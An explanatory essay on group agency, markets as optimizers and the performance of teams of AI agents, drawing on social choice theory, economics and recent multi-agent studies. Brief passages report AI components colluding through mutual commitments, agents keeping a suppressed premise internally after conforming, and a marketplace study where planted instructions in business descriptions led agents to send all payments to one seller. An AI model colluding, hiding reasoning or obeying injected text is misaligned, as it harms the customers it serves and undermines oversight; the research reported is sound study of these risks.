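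These theorems show that every such rule fails for some combinations of opinions, but not that failures are common. Majority voting works if the members can line up so that, for every claim, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other. The majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, whose opinions are consistent. For example, if the third keeper ranked the levels high, medium, low, majorities would produce the second keeper's ranking and the circle would disappear. Discussion can sometimes bring a group closer to this pattern.

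### Ways out and what they cost

A group that can't count on such a pattern has to give something up. The table shows what would happen in the court case under several rules.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Vote on contract and breach, then infer liability | Liable, although two judges disagree |
| Vote only on liability | Not liable, with no agreed reason |
| Vote on contract, then on liability, then infer whether there was a breach | Not liable because there was no breach, although two judges saw one |
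| Let one judge decide everything | Whatever that judge thinks |
| Accept only claims with more than two-thirds support | No decision on any of the questions |

Deciding by premises gives the court a verdict and reasons for it, but it also gives judges a motive to misreport their opinions. Judge 1, who thinks there was a contract but no breach, can change the verdict to "not liable" by claiming there was no contract either. Dietrich and List prove that if a rule always gives consistent answers to questions connected in this way, gives everyone equal weight and has no built-in bias between sets of answers, somebody will sometimes be able to pull a group answer toward their own by misreporting. But members may not know enough about one another's votes to do this, or may care too much about honesty.

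Deciding in sequence gives power to whoever sets the order. A group can also end up deciding this way without anyone planning it. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defense. When the party considers the rest of the budget in September, its earlier votes limit what it can consistently decide, whatever most members now think. The party can reopen an earlier decision, but then its past votes are a poor guide to its goals.

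Another option is to leave each premise to specialists. In the court case, one panel might examine the contract and another the defendant's conduct. List describes this as a division of labor in *Group knowledge and group rationality*. A large engineering firm could hardly work any other way. But members no longer have an equal say on every question, and the result may depend on who chooses the specialists. The group may also reach a decision that no member would have made alone.

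Requiring more than two-thirds support rules out contradictions in the court case because any three majorities of that size share at least one member, whose opinions are consistent. But the rule also leads to stalemate, because with only three judges it requires unanimity, and the three don't all agree on any claim in the table.

### Agents or useful fictions?

List and Pettit argue in their book *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can be an agent in its own right if it keeps its judgments and goals consistent. Not every group qualifies. List points out that the people who happen to be in London's Leicester Square at some moment don't act on shared judgments, but a committee with clear procedures might.

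One of List and Pettit's examples shows why they don't reduce such a group's views to those of its members. Three employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each thinks the purchase makes sense only if the danger is serious, the guard works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each accepts two of these conditions and rejects a different one, so all three oppose the purchase. But each condition has majority support, so if the company votes on the conditions separately and acts on the results, it buys a guard that none of its owners wants. To predict this, we need to know the company's procedure and the employees' opinions on the conditions, not just their opinions on the purchase.

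*The Normative Standing of Group Agents* (2012) describes List and Pettit as holding that groups literally have attitudes, but that good explanations of what groups do should not posit forces above individual attitudes and behavior. They therefore don't claim that a company has any power beyond what its members do.

The philosopher Lars Moen doubts that this is enough to make groups real agents. *Groups as fictional agents* (2023) argues that group agency is a fiction, though it can be useful. *Eliminating Group Agency* argues that we can expect members to vote strategically. In the company above, one employee can block the purchase by falsely denying that the danger is serious. All three employees want that result, so the procedure that was supposed to give the company a mind of its own may make no difference.

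Moen's objection is strong when members know how the others will vote and care mostly about the final decision. It is weaker for a large organization where people answer narrow questions and never see what their answers lead to. A useful fiction would still be enough for measuring optimization power, because we only need a stable ranking that fits what the group does, whether it comes from the group's procedures or from members who get around them. Strategic voting can't be relied on to produce such a ranking, because the three keepers don't all want the same level.

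### Adding up utilities

Simple majority votes ignore how strongly people feel. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi showed what follows if a group takes this into account. Suppose that each member, and the group as a whole, obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, and so acts as if maximizing expected utility. Suppose also that everyone agrees on the probabilities, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are. Then, apart from a constant, the group's utility has to be a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

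group utility = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

If the group also prefers whatever all its members prefer, we can choose weights that are not negative.

If the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, its utility can depend only on theirs. A coin flip between two outcomes gives each member the average of their utilities for those outcomes, and it must also give the group the average of its own. Only a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant, always meets this condition.

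Here is how it might work for the keepers:

| Utility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeper 1 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Keeper 2 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Keeper 3 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Equal weights | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Keeper 3 counts double | 18 | 16 | 25 |

Ranking the levels by a weighted sum of the keepers' utilities removes the circle. With equal weights, the group ranks the levels medium, high, low, so low water is worth 0 bits. If the third keeper counts double, the ranking is high, low, medium, and low water is worth 0.58 bits. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. The members' choices can't determine them either, because multiplying all of one keeper's utilities by ten wouldn't change anything that keeper does. The theorem also combines only the members' goals, not their ability to achieve them, so a group can have a coherent weighted sum and be too disorganized to raise it.

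Some people reject the axioms for groups. Suppose two people want the same house and count equally. A weighted sum gives the same total whether the first person gets it, the second gets it or they toss a coin. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss may be better because it gives both a fair chance. A group that strictly prefers the coin toss violates the axioms, but it doesn't seem confused.

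A more serious problem for real groups is that members disagree about probabilities. Suppose two keepers can bet on whether it will rain, and each is 90 percent sure of winning. The loser pays $100, of which the winner gets $80 and a bookmaker keeps $20. If utility is money, each keeper expects to gain 0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 100 = $62, so both want to bet. But together they would lose $20 whether or not it rains, so a group that weights them equally will reject the bet regardless of the probability it assigns to rain.

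Unequal weights don't solve the problem, though they could make this particular bet look good. The economist Philippe Mongin showed in 1995 that if members differ enough in both beliefs and values, a group with its own probabilities and utilities can respect all their unanimous preferences only by copying one member. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler showed in 2004 that a group can average both its members' beliefs and their utilities if it has to respect unanimity only when members agree on the relevant probabilities. This restriction seems sensible, since the keepers agree on the bet only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the weather.

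### Committees inside a single agent

A single agent may also have parts with different goals. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth describes an agent as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function and a veto over any change. For example, a delivery robot might have one subagent that values speed and another that values saving power. The robot will switch to a plan that is faster and uses less power than its current one. But if one plan is faster and the other uses less power, the robot keeps whichever it already has, because one subagent would veto the switch.

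Such preferences are incomplete, because the robot neither ranks one of these plans above the other nor treats them as equally good. It can't be led in a circle as the keepers can, since every change helps one subagent and hurts neither. Still, no single utility function describes it, and its final plan depends on where it started. (Wentworth suggests that markets work like this too.)

Wentworth and David Lorell later argued in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that such committees tend to turn into single maximizers. Suppose the robot will get one of two opportunities, with equal probability. The first would give the speed subagent 3 units of utility and take 1 from the power subagent. The second would do the reverse. If each subagent has a veto, the robot refuses either opportunity and neither subagent gains anything. If they agree in advance to give up their vetoes and accept either opportunity,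 each can expect to gain (3 − 1)/2 = 1 unit, and the robot behaves as if it were maximizing the sum of their utilities.

This is a good reason to expect some pressure toward a single goal, but it depends on several things. The agreement has to be binding, because once an opportunity arrives, one subagent would like its veto back. The subagents also have to foresee the opportunities, roughly agree on how likely they are, and settle on weights. Sami Petersen argued in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) that an agent can avoid plans that are worse by its own standards without ever completing its preferences. In the example, the robot should not refuse both opportunities, but it could plan to accept both, only the first or only the second. Each of these plans maximizes some weighted sum, but the robot need not use the same weights for its next decision.

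AI developers face a related question when they build a system from parts with different objectives. Yudkowsky has warned that people who don't know how to achieve something safely with one AI shouldn't imagine they can do it with two or more. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replies in Arbital's *On heterogeneous objectives* that many useful systems have no explicit overall goal. A self-driving car has separate components for vision, control and route planning, and none of them contains a definition of driving well.

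Christiano takes the possibility of collusion seriously, though. Suppose two agents can each steal a cookie for 1 point. An agent that stops the other's theft gets 1 point, and the thief loses 2. If each agent can commit to stopping the other only if the other stops it, both will steal and neither will interfere, even though the incentives seem to rule out theft. Banning such commitments may not help, because agents that meet repeatedly can reach the same result by retaliating. Christiano concludes that if parts of a system pursue long-term goals of their own, designers should expect them to optimize some combination of those goals.

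Christiano thinks the risk is much lower for parts trained only to do well on each immediate decision. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, adjusts a part to do better on the case in front of it. Under simplifying assumptions, the part does nearly as well in total as any fixed alternative would on the same cases. A part that scores a point for stopping a theft would therefore learn to stop it, even if the other part retaliated later. These assumptions don't hold for neural networks in general, and he acknowledges that training might produce a part that makes long-term plans and colludes. So whether a system of parts has one goal depends on what the parts are trying to achieve and what agreements they can keep, not just on the objectives they are trained on.

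### Groups of language models

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether groups of language models fall into the discursive dilemma. But several experiments from 2026 show that such groups reach agreement easily, and that the agreement can be misleading.

In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) used AI agents to recreate 100 human groups that had discussed the Wason task, a puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Each agent received one human participant's initial answer and then joined a discussion. Between 24 and 57 percent of the human groups reached full consensus, depending on how Shao scored them, partly because about a fifth of the people never posted. In comparisons designed to reduce such differences, the AI groups' consensus rate was still about 34 percentage points higher in chat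 mode and 44 points higher in reasoning mode, but consensus among the agents didn't track accuracy.

Agents may also agree on an answer while still representing different premises. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), some agents gave in to a unanimous majority and stopped stating an intermediate step in their original reasoning. In three of the four models tested, a tool for reading a model's internal activity could still detect that step. Some of these agents may have worked the step out again from the question rather than secretly kept their original opinion, since agents that gave in represented it even when their own earlier answer was hidden or removed. Artificially strengthening the step restored the original answer only in the Qwen models.

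Discussion can also remove the reasons for a conclusion. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) examined cases that a model could judge correctly when it had all the facts. After groups of agents discussed these cases, 19.2 percent of the final judgments were wrong. The majority's position also tended to match the underlying model's answer when prompted directly. Such agreement may spare a group from the discursive dilemma, but mainly because its members judge cases alike, which is close to letting one judge decide everything.

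Coherence is harder to achieve on value questions. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) covers 1,980 discussions among groups of five agents on 12 topics from citizens' assemblies. The discussions were about as orderly as human ones but produced only small gains in intersubjective consistency. Deliberation researchers use this term for whether people who agree about the considerations also agree about the options, not for logical consistency. The gains were mostly on tractable questions rather than ethically contested ones, and giving the agents different personas did not make them deliberate like people.

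## Is a market an optimizer?

People in a market can coordinate their work without agreeing on a goal or even meeting. Friedrich Hayek, an economist and critic of central planning, attributed this to prices in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He pointed out that much useful knowledge is local and short-lived. A shipper knows which vessel is about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which flat will be free next week. A planning office can't collect such facts as statistics, because statistics lump together items that differ in place and quality, and a decision may depend on those differences.

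Suppose tin becomes scarce, either because a mine has closed or because somebody has found a new use for it. The price rises, and tens of thousands of manufacturers use less tin. Few of them know why it is scarce, and they don't need to, since the right response is the same in both cases. Demand also rises for tin's substitutes, and then for the substitutes of those substitutes. Hayek thought prices could bring about the solution that a single mind with all the information might have reached, though he added that the adjustments are probably never perfect. His essay explains how prices can coordinate people but doesn't measure how close any market comes to that solution.

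In a competitive equilibrium, everyone buys the best bundle of goods they can afford at the going prices, and supply equals demand for every good. By the first welfare theorem, such an equilibrium is Pareto efficient, which means that nobody can become better off without somebody else becoming worse off.

The proof starts by supposing that dividing the same goods differently would make Alice better off and nobody worse off. Alice's new bundle must cost more than she can afford, or she would have bought it already. Nobody else's new bundle can cost less than their old one, or they could have bought it and had money left over for something even better. So the new bundles together must cost more than the old ones, which is impossible, because they contain the same goods at the same prices.

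This assumes that everyone always wants a little more of something and knows what they are buying. It also assumes that no trader, or group of colluding traders, can influence prices, and that everything people care about has a price. A factory that pollutes a river for free breaks the last assumption.

### What does a market maximize?

Pareto efficiency alone doesn't rank outcomes. It is efficient for Alice to own everything, and also efficient for Bob to own everything. In 1960 the economist Takashi Negishi showed that a competitive equilibrium also maximizes a weighted sum of people's utilities, as long as nobody's benefit from an extra good rises as they get more. Harsanyi's theorem about group goals left such weights open, but here the market sets them. Each person's weight is the inverse of their marginal utility of income (how much they would benefit from one more dollar). A dollar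 usually matters less to the rich, so they get more weight. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on Negishi's paper, points out that the people who need goods least count the most.

Suppose Alice and Bob own 900 peppers and 900 mushrooms between them. For someone with p peppers and m mushrooms,

Alice's utility = log p + ½ log m

Bob's utility = ½ log p + log m

so Alice cares more about peppers and Bob about mushrooms. The table shows the equilibrium when either of them has 80 percent of the wealth.

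| | Alice has 80 percent | Bob has 80 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's goods | 800 peppers, 600 mushrooms | 300 peppers, 100 mushrooms |
| Bob's goods | 100 peppers, 300 mushrooms | 600 peppers, 800 mushrooms |
| Price of a mushroom | 0.67 peppers | 1.5 peppers |
| Sum that the market maximizes | 0.8 × Alice's utility + 0.2 × Bob's | 0.2 × Alice's utility + 0.8 × Bob's |

Each trader's weight equals their share of total income, as in a small economy worked out in *The Economy's Potential* (2022). *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* calls this principle "one dollar one vote".

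Negishi's result is weaker evidence of optimization than it looks, because under the same assumption about benefits, any efficient allocation maximizes some weighted sum, however it came about. Working out the weights only after seeing the allocation is much like seeing a series of coin flips and then positing a mind that wanted exactly that series. The claim becomes testable if we know people's wealth in advance and the weights stay fixed across many market decisions. But trade, luck and inheritance keep changing people's wealth, and the weights change with it.

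### The argument over peppers and mushrooms

John Wentworth, who proposed modeling some agents as committees with vetoes, concluded from this that markets in general don't have a utility function. Alice and Bob come from a published dialogue based on a debate about that conclusion between Wentworth and Nate Soares, another AI alignment researcher.

Suppose a stranger offers Alice and Bob's market one pepper in exchange for one mushroom. If Alice has most of the wealth, a mushroom is worth less than a pepper and the market accepts. If Bob has most of it, the market refuses and would make the opposite trade. The market has 900 peppers and 900 mushrooms in both cases, so no fixed ranking of total goods fits both choices. An observer who sees only the totals therefore can't calculate how many bits of optimization the market has exerted.

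Knowing the price isn't enough either. Suppose a mushroom costs 3 peppers, and somebody makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer of 30,000 peppers for 5,000 mushrooms. If Alice owns nearly everything, with 60,000 peppers and 10,000 mushrooms, she accepts. If Bob owns nearly everything, with 15,000 peppers and 10,000 mushrooms, he refuses, because losing half the mushrooms hurts him more. (The dialogue's own figures contain a slip in a derivative, so these are different ones that make the same point.)

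Soares replied that the dialogue's market looks inconsistent only because we are ranking the wrong things. A market can rank allocations, which specify who has what, and it isn't odd to treat a pepper for Alice differently from a pepper for Bob.

Wentworth answered that the market would still pass up certain gains. Suppose two trades are available. In one, Alice loses 1 pepper and Bob gains 2 mushrooms. In the other, Alice gains 3 peppers and Bob loses 2 mushrooms. Alice blocks the first trade and Bob blocks the second, although both trades together would leave Alice 2 peppers richer and Bob no worse off. Soares thought that smart traders would accept both, after which Alice would give Bob a pepper. Wentworth partly agreed, but he pointed out that such side deals take place at prices other than the market's, and that many real systems don't make them. For example, the pancreas and the thalamus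 both use the body's energy, but an argument about what rational traders would do doesn't imply that these organs would make side deals over it.

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell later agreed with Soares, at least about traders who can sign binding contracts. They asked economists who think that no single utility function describes real markets, "why aren't you rich yet?" If traders are passing up gains, a broker could arrange the missing contracts and charge a fee.

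The broker might still fail, because contracts cost money to write and enforce, and traders may hide how much they value a deal to try to get better terms. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no voluntary scheme without an outside subsidy can generally guarantee every worthwhile trade when the buyer and seller each keep their valuation private.

If Alice and Bob shared the same beliefs about what might happen and agreed in advance to insure each other against every change of fortune, their weights would stay fixed and their market would act like a single optimizer. In real markets, people can insure against only some changes, and nobody can insure against being born poor. So Soares may well be right about ideal traders, but Wentworth's original picture seems closer to real markets.

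### Predictions you can't beat and plans you can't beat

A market without a fixed goal can still be very good at forecasting. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls a system epistemically efficient relative to you if you can't predict which way its estimates will be wrong, and instrumentally efficient if you can't think of a strategy that would serve its goals better than the one it chose.

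The short-term prices of heavily traded assets come close to epistemic efficiency for almost everyone. Anyone who claims to reliably predict 10 percent monthly moves in the share prices of large American companies is almost certainly mistaken. Those prices can still turn out to be badly wrong, but if traders could tell in which direction, they would buy or sell until the error disappeared. This works only where people can profit from correcting a price. Nobody can easily bet against a single overpriced house, so house prices can stay predictably too high.

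Asset markets have no counterpart to instrumental efficiency, because prices don't provide a way to choose between plans. As Arbital points out, nobody knows how to spend $100 million on a well-traded market and get back a nuclear reactor design that no human could improve. A falling share price might show Boeing's directors that investors dislike a new aircraft, but it wouldn't give them a better wing design.

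### How hard is it to find an equilibrium?

The welfare theorem and Negishi's result describe markets in equilibrium but don't cover how markets get there. Finding an equilibrium can be hard even for a computer given everyone's preferences. Computer scientists often study this problem using Fisher markets, in which buyers with fixed budgets divide up a fixed supply of goods. The calculation is fast if a buyer gets the same benefit from every unit of a good. It can become hard if the benefit drops in steps, for example when a second loaf of bread is worth less than the first.

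*Constant Inapproximability for Fisher Markets* (Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues, 2026) proved that this second problem is PPAD-complete, even if supply and demand for each good only have to match to within about 9 percent of supply. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, including the search for Nash equilibria in games. A fast method for any PPAD-complete problem would give a fast method for the whole class. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, but nobody has proved that none does.

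The proof constructs a market that encodes a logic circuit. Each good represents a variable, with a low price for 0, a high price for 1 and anything between them for "undecided". Small groups of buyers act as the circuit's gates. In one kind of gate, when the price of one good is high, two buyers spend in a way that keeps the price of another good low. Any prices that nearly balance supply and demand then give a valid set of values for the circuit, and finding such values is known to be PPAD-complete. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues, 2026) raised the margin from 9 to 11 percent and showed that the problem stays hard even if all buyers have equal budgets.

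So we can't assume that a real market reaches equilibrium. If ordinary bargaining always reached it quickly, a computer could find the equilibrium quickly by simulating the bargainers, and most researchers think no fast method exists.

These results concern the worst cases, though, and an ordinary market, such as one for bread, is unlikely to encode a logic circuit. Fast methods exist for markets with only a few kinds of goods, and for markets, such as Alice and Bob's, where a rise in one price never reduces demand for other goods.

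An allocation that falls short of equilibrium may also be good enough. *Approximating Competitive Equilibrium by Nash Welfare* (Garg, Tao and Végh, 2024) studies the allocation that maximizes Nash welfare, which is the geometric mean of the buyers' utilities, weighted by their budgets. A computer can quickly approximate this allocation as closely as desired. At suitable prices, the allocation gives every buyer at least half the utility of the best bundle they could afford. In markets with stepwise preferences like those above, it also gives every buyer at least half the utility they would get in any equilibrium. If a market does reach an equilibrium, that equilibrium achieves more than 69 percent of the highest possible Nash welfare.

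Half is a modest guarantee. Deligkas and colleagues show that getting every buyer very close to their best bundle is also PPAD-hard, if an unproven conjecture is true. The computer also needs everyone's utility function, which includes the kind of dispersed knowledge that Hayek thought no central office could collect.

### Markets made of AI agents

In a simulated market, the experimenters choose everyone's preferences, so they can measure how far the market falls short of the best possible outcome. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a market simulated at Microsoft, in which some AI agents shopped for customers and others sold for restaurants or contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted certain items and amenities, such as crispy flautas and live music, and got no value from an order that was missing even one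 of them. A complete order was worth twice the average price of its items to the customer. The customers' agents had to find suitable businesses, ask them about prices and amenities, and pay for one of their offers.

Bansal and colleagues measured consumer welfare, which is the value of the customers' orders minus what they paid, and compared it with the best possible total. When each agent started with the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the optimum. Agents that had to search for themselves did worse, but those using commercial models still beat a simple rule of choosing the cheapest business with the right menu, regardless of amenities.

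More choice made outcomes worse. When searches in the restaurant market returned 100 results instead of three, consumer welfare fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small share of the businesses they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this didn't improve its outcomes.

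One likely reason is that the agents rarely compared offers. They accepted the first offer 60 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the market, and seldom took the third. A restaurant in such a market gains more by answering quickly than by cutting its prices or improving its food. Its prices then have little effect on who buys what, so the mechanism Hayek described stops working.

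Some agents were also easy to manipulate. When a business added fake instructions to its description telling agents to choose it, agents running GPT-4o often sent it all their payments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly every trick, but in some tests it always took the first offer. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may compare offers better. Customers in a lasting market would also learn from earlier purchases, which these agents couldn't do.

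### Strong by which measure?

Consumer welfare leaves out what businesses gain. Suppose a meal is worth $20 to a customer and costs $5 to make. If the customer's agent pays $14 instead of $10, consumer welfare falls from $10 to $6, but the restaurant gains $4. Total surplus, the value of the meal minus the cost of making it, is $15 either way. A market where agents overpay can therefore do badly on consumer welfare and still maximize total surplus.

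A market can do well, measured by total surplus, even if its traders have almost no skill. In 1993 the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder ran simulated auctions in which computer programs made random offers, subject only to a rule against trading at a loss. The programs captured nearly all of the available surplus, about as much as human traders did. Adding up the programs' separate optimization power would miss most of this surplus, which came from the rules of the auction. The market was very simple, though, with a single good and values that the experimenters fixed in advance.

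Once we have chosen a measure and a baseline, we can express a market's success in bits. Suppose eight people want the last ticket to a concert and would otherwise enter a lottery for it. If the market sells the ticket to whoever will pay the most, it produces the best of eight equally likely outcomes by total surplus, which is 3 bits. If four people with less money would enjoy the concert more than the buyer, the same sale is only fifth best by enjoyment, which is 0.68 bits. Neither figure would help us predict how well a market could do a different task, such as designing the concert hall.

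## How much do AI agents gain by working in teams?

A software company can run a hundred copies of the same AI agent. An agent of this kind is a language model that repeatedly takes an action, such as searching the web or running code, reads the result and decides what to do next. Copies that share a goal avoid many of the disputes that complicate committees and markets, so experimenters can see what extra agents add by giving the same task to one agent and to a team.

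### Team designs and fair tests

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compare a single agent with four kinds of team.

| Design | How the agents work together |
|---|---|
| Independent | Each agent works alone, and the system combines their results |
| Centralized | A lead agent hands out the work and checks what comes back |
| Decentralized | The agents exchange messages directly, with no lead |
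| Hybrid | A lead agent directs the others, who can also talk to one another |

A system that uses tools and checks its own work still counts as a single agent if one model makes every decision in a single sequence.

Suppose an agent has a 30 percent chance of solving a problem each time it tries. At least one of three independent copies will solve it with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. If something can pick out the correct answer, the team more than doubles the success rate even though its members never communicate. But one agent with three attempts would do just as well. A fair test must therefore give the single agent the same tools and the same amount of computing as the team.

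Some early enthusiasm for large teams came from tests that showed the value of more attempts rather than of working together. *More Agents Is All You Need*, a 2024 paper, reported higher scores on several benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) when a model answered each problem many times and a vote decided the final answer.

Teams of AI agents win less often against stronger baselines. *PACE* (2026), which pools results from many studies, finds that teams outperformed a single agent giving one answer in 37 percent of 358 comparisons. When the single agent could make several attempts, teams outperformed it in only 24 percent of 360 comparisons. One study supplied 180 of the 358 one-answer comparisons, so these figures describe the tests researchers happened to run, not agent teams in general.

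Tran and Kiela's *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) controls the budget more directly. It gives one agent and five kinds of team the same number of "thinking tokens", the word fragments a model writes while reasoning, to answer questions that require several facts. According to *PACE*, teams led by about 8 percentage points with a budget of 100 tokens, which was too few for one agent to finish its reasoning. From 500 tokens up, the single agent led by 1 to 3.5 points. The main exception was when the single agent could no longer make good use of the material it was given, in which case splitting the material among several agents may help.

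### Which tasks suit a team

Kim and colleagues tested 260 combinations of model, team design and task, keeping tools, prompts and computing budgets the same. The tasks came from six benchmarks, and the models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

Teams gained the most on financial analysis, where those with a lead agent scored 80.8 percent higher than a single agent. This gain is relative, so it would raise a score of 30 percent to about 54 percent. Teams did worst on planning in a game, where every team design scored at least 39 percent lower than a single agent, and independent agents scored 70 percent lower. On web browsing, decentralized teams gained 9.2 percent.

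A financial question often splits into parts, such as a company's sales and its costs, that different agents can research separately. In the planning game, each step changes what the next one has to be. An agent that takes over halfway needs to know everything that has happened so far, but it gets only a summary. The token budget is fixed, so writing the summary also leaves fewer tokens for the plan. Performance also suffered on tasks that need many different tools, because each agent's share of the budget was too small to use the tools well.

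By Kim and colleagues' measure, teams whose agents worked independently amplified errors by a factor of 17.2. Teams with a lead agent amplified them by a factor of only 4.4, because the lead could catch mistakes before combining the results.

Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent scored above about 45 percent. A strong agent leaves less room for improvement, while the overhead of coordination remains. Kim and colleagues' statistical model accounts for only about 37 percent of the variation in scores (a cross-validated R² of 0.373), so it is a poor guide to how much a particular team will gain. It is better at choosing between designs, identifying the best one in 87 percent of cases held back for testing. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), calls the threshold a practical selection rule and not a universal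 principle. That seems right, since 45 percent on one benchmark may require much more skill than 45 percent on another.

*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with six published team designs on 3,302 problems from ten benchmarks. All seven used GPT-4.1 and had access to the same tools. The single agent got 76.7 percent of the problems right. Only one team design, EvoAgent, did better. It got 79.7 percent right and used 27 percent more tokens than the single agent. Nearly two-thirds of its net gain came from a single benchmark of reasoning puzzles.

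The other five designs trailed by 1.7 to 8.8 points. ChatEval, in which agents with different roles discuss an answer, used more than four times as many tokens as the single agent. It raised the score for following detailed instructions from 63 to 85 percent, but cut the score on competition mathematics from 49 to 4 percent. One problem is that discussion can replace a correct answer with a wrong one. On 371 school mathematics problems, ChatEval changed a correct first answer to a wrong final answer 36 times, and corrected a wrong first answer only 6 times.

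This comparison isn't perfectly matched either, because Fu and colleagues limited the number of steps in each run, not the total number of tokens. Three of the losing teams used less than half as many tokens as the single agent, so they might have done better with an equal budget. One of the three, Jarvis, solved 47 percent of a separate set of 165 tasks that involve searching the web and inspecting files, while the single agent solved 38 percent. Jarvis also used 28 percent fewer tokens on those tasks, but Fu and colleagues ran that test only once.

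### Finishing sooner

A team of agents may work faster than a single agent even if its results are no better. Mieczkowski and colleagues measured this with teams of one to five agents in a study of AI teams and Amdahl's law, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026. Each team had to write 20 small pieces of software. In a highly parallel version of the job, 18 of the pieces were independent. In a mixed version, 10 were independent and the other 10 had to be done in order. In a highly serial version, 16 depended on one another.

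Amdahl's law implies that five agents could work at most 3.6 times as fast as one in the parallel version, 1.7 times in the mixed version and 1.2 times in the serial version. The teams' actual speedups followed the same order. Teams of all sizes typically worked 2.2 times as fast as one agent in the parallel version, and teams gained almost nothing in the serial version. Even in the parallel version, teams running Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell well short of the limit, while teams running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed close to it.

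In these tests, the experimenters assigned the pieces in advance. When agents have to divide the work themselves, they send more messages and sometimes overwrite one another's files. A lead agent reduces these conflicts, but then one slow agent can delay the whole team.

*Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, reports a test with more recent models and larger jobs. The company had OpenAI's GPT 6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 build 50 web applications. Each model worked either alone or as the lead of a team with up to five other agents at a time, and ran at two levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before acting. An application's score is the share of its tests that it passed.

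| Model and effort | Score, one agent | Score, team | Cost, one agent | Cost, team | Minutes, one agent | Minutes, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol, medium | 77.6% | 84.9% | $1.22 | $3.07 | 12 | 12 |
| Sol, maximum | 89.0% | 90.4% | $4.82 | $8.54 | 38 | 28 |
| Opus, medium | 91.5% | 91.2% | $4.08 | $9.10 | 20 | 27 |
| Opus, maximum | 89.8% | 93.2% | $23.77 | $122 | 75 | 174 |

Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents, mostly because every agent kept rereading the specification and its own notes. Only Sol's gain at medium effort was statistically significant. Vals AI ran each setup once, so it could easily have missed small gains. The 3.4-point difference for Opus at maximum effort, for example, is compatible with a true effect anywhere from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 8.3.

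By the 45 percent rule, Sol should have worked alone, because it passed 78 percent of the tests without a team. But that rule came from experiments with equal budgets, and Sol's team cost two and a half times as much as the single agent. Another way to use extra money is to run a single Sol agent at higher effort. At maximum effort, a single agent scored 4 points more than the medium-effort team and cost $1.75 more per application, but it took three times as long.

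The runtimes show that how much of the work has to happen in sequence depends on how the team organizes it as well as on the task. Sol split each application among several agents within minutes. Opus usually started by writing a description of how the parts would fit together, then started builders and testers in groups, one after another. Opus's teams therefore took longer than a single agent on the same 50 applications, while Sol's teams took the same time or less.

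Larger projects create more opportunities for conflict. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes teams of 10 to 80 agents that each spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. To change the game, an agent had to propose the change and get it merged into the shared program. Larger teams merged a smaller share of their proposals, and the drop was steep for the older models. Teams of 80 agents made 876 proposals with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, but settled few of them.

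Two newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent stuck to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 had a high merge rate while also doing a lot of work on shared files. Assigning roles or making one agent CEO made little difference. All the games were bad, with confusing interfaces and a pace no human player could follow, so a team can get much better at coordinating without making anything people want.

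Checking a mathematical proof by computer is a more promising job for a large team, because the computer can verify each step separately, so agents don't have to trust one another's work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its agents had translated a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) says this took eleven days of largely autonomous work. Mathematicians had known since the 1990s the theorem was true, so the agents' contribution was to formalize it quickly.

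### Covering more ground

Some jobs have many possible solutions, or many places to look for one. In one such job, Anthropic gave 45 agents running Mythos Preview a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. They found 266 flaws, while agents that worked independently, each in an assigned part of the code, found 21.

Cooperation may not explain this large difference, because the team used 27 million tokens and the independent agents only 6.5 million. The independent agents also had to stay within the core code, while the team could search anywhere and made about half of its discoveries outside it. Within the core code, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable in flaws found per token. The team still missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, so someone who wants to find as many flaws as possible might do best to use both methods.

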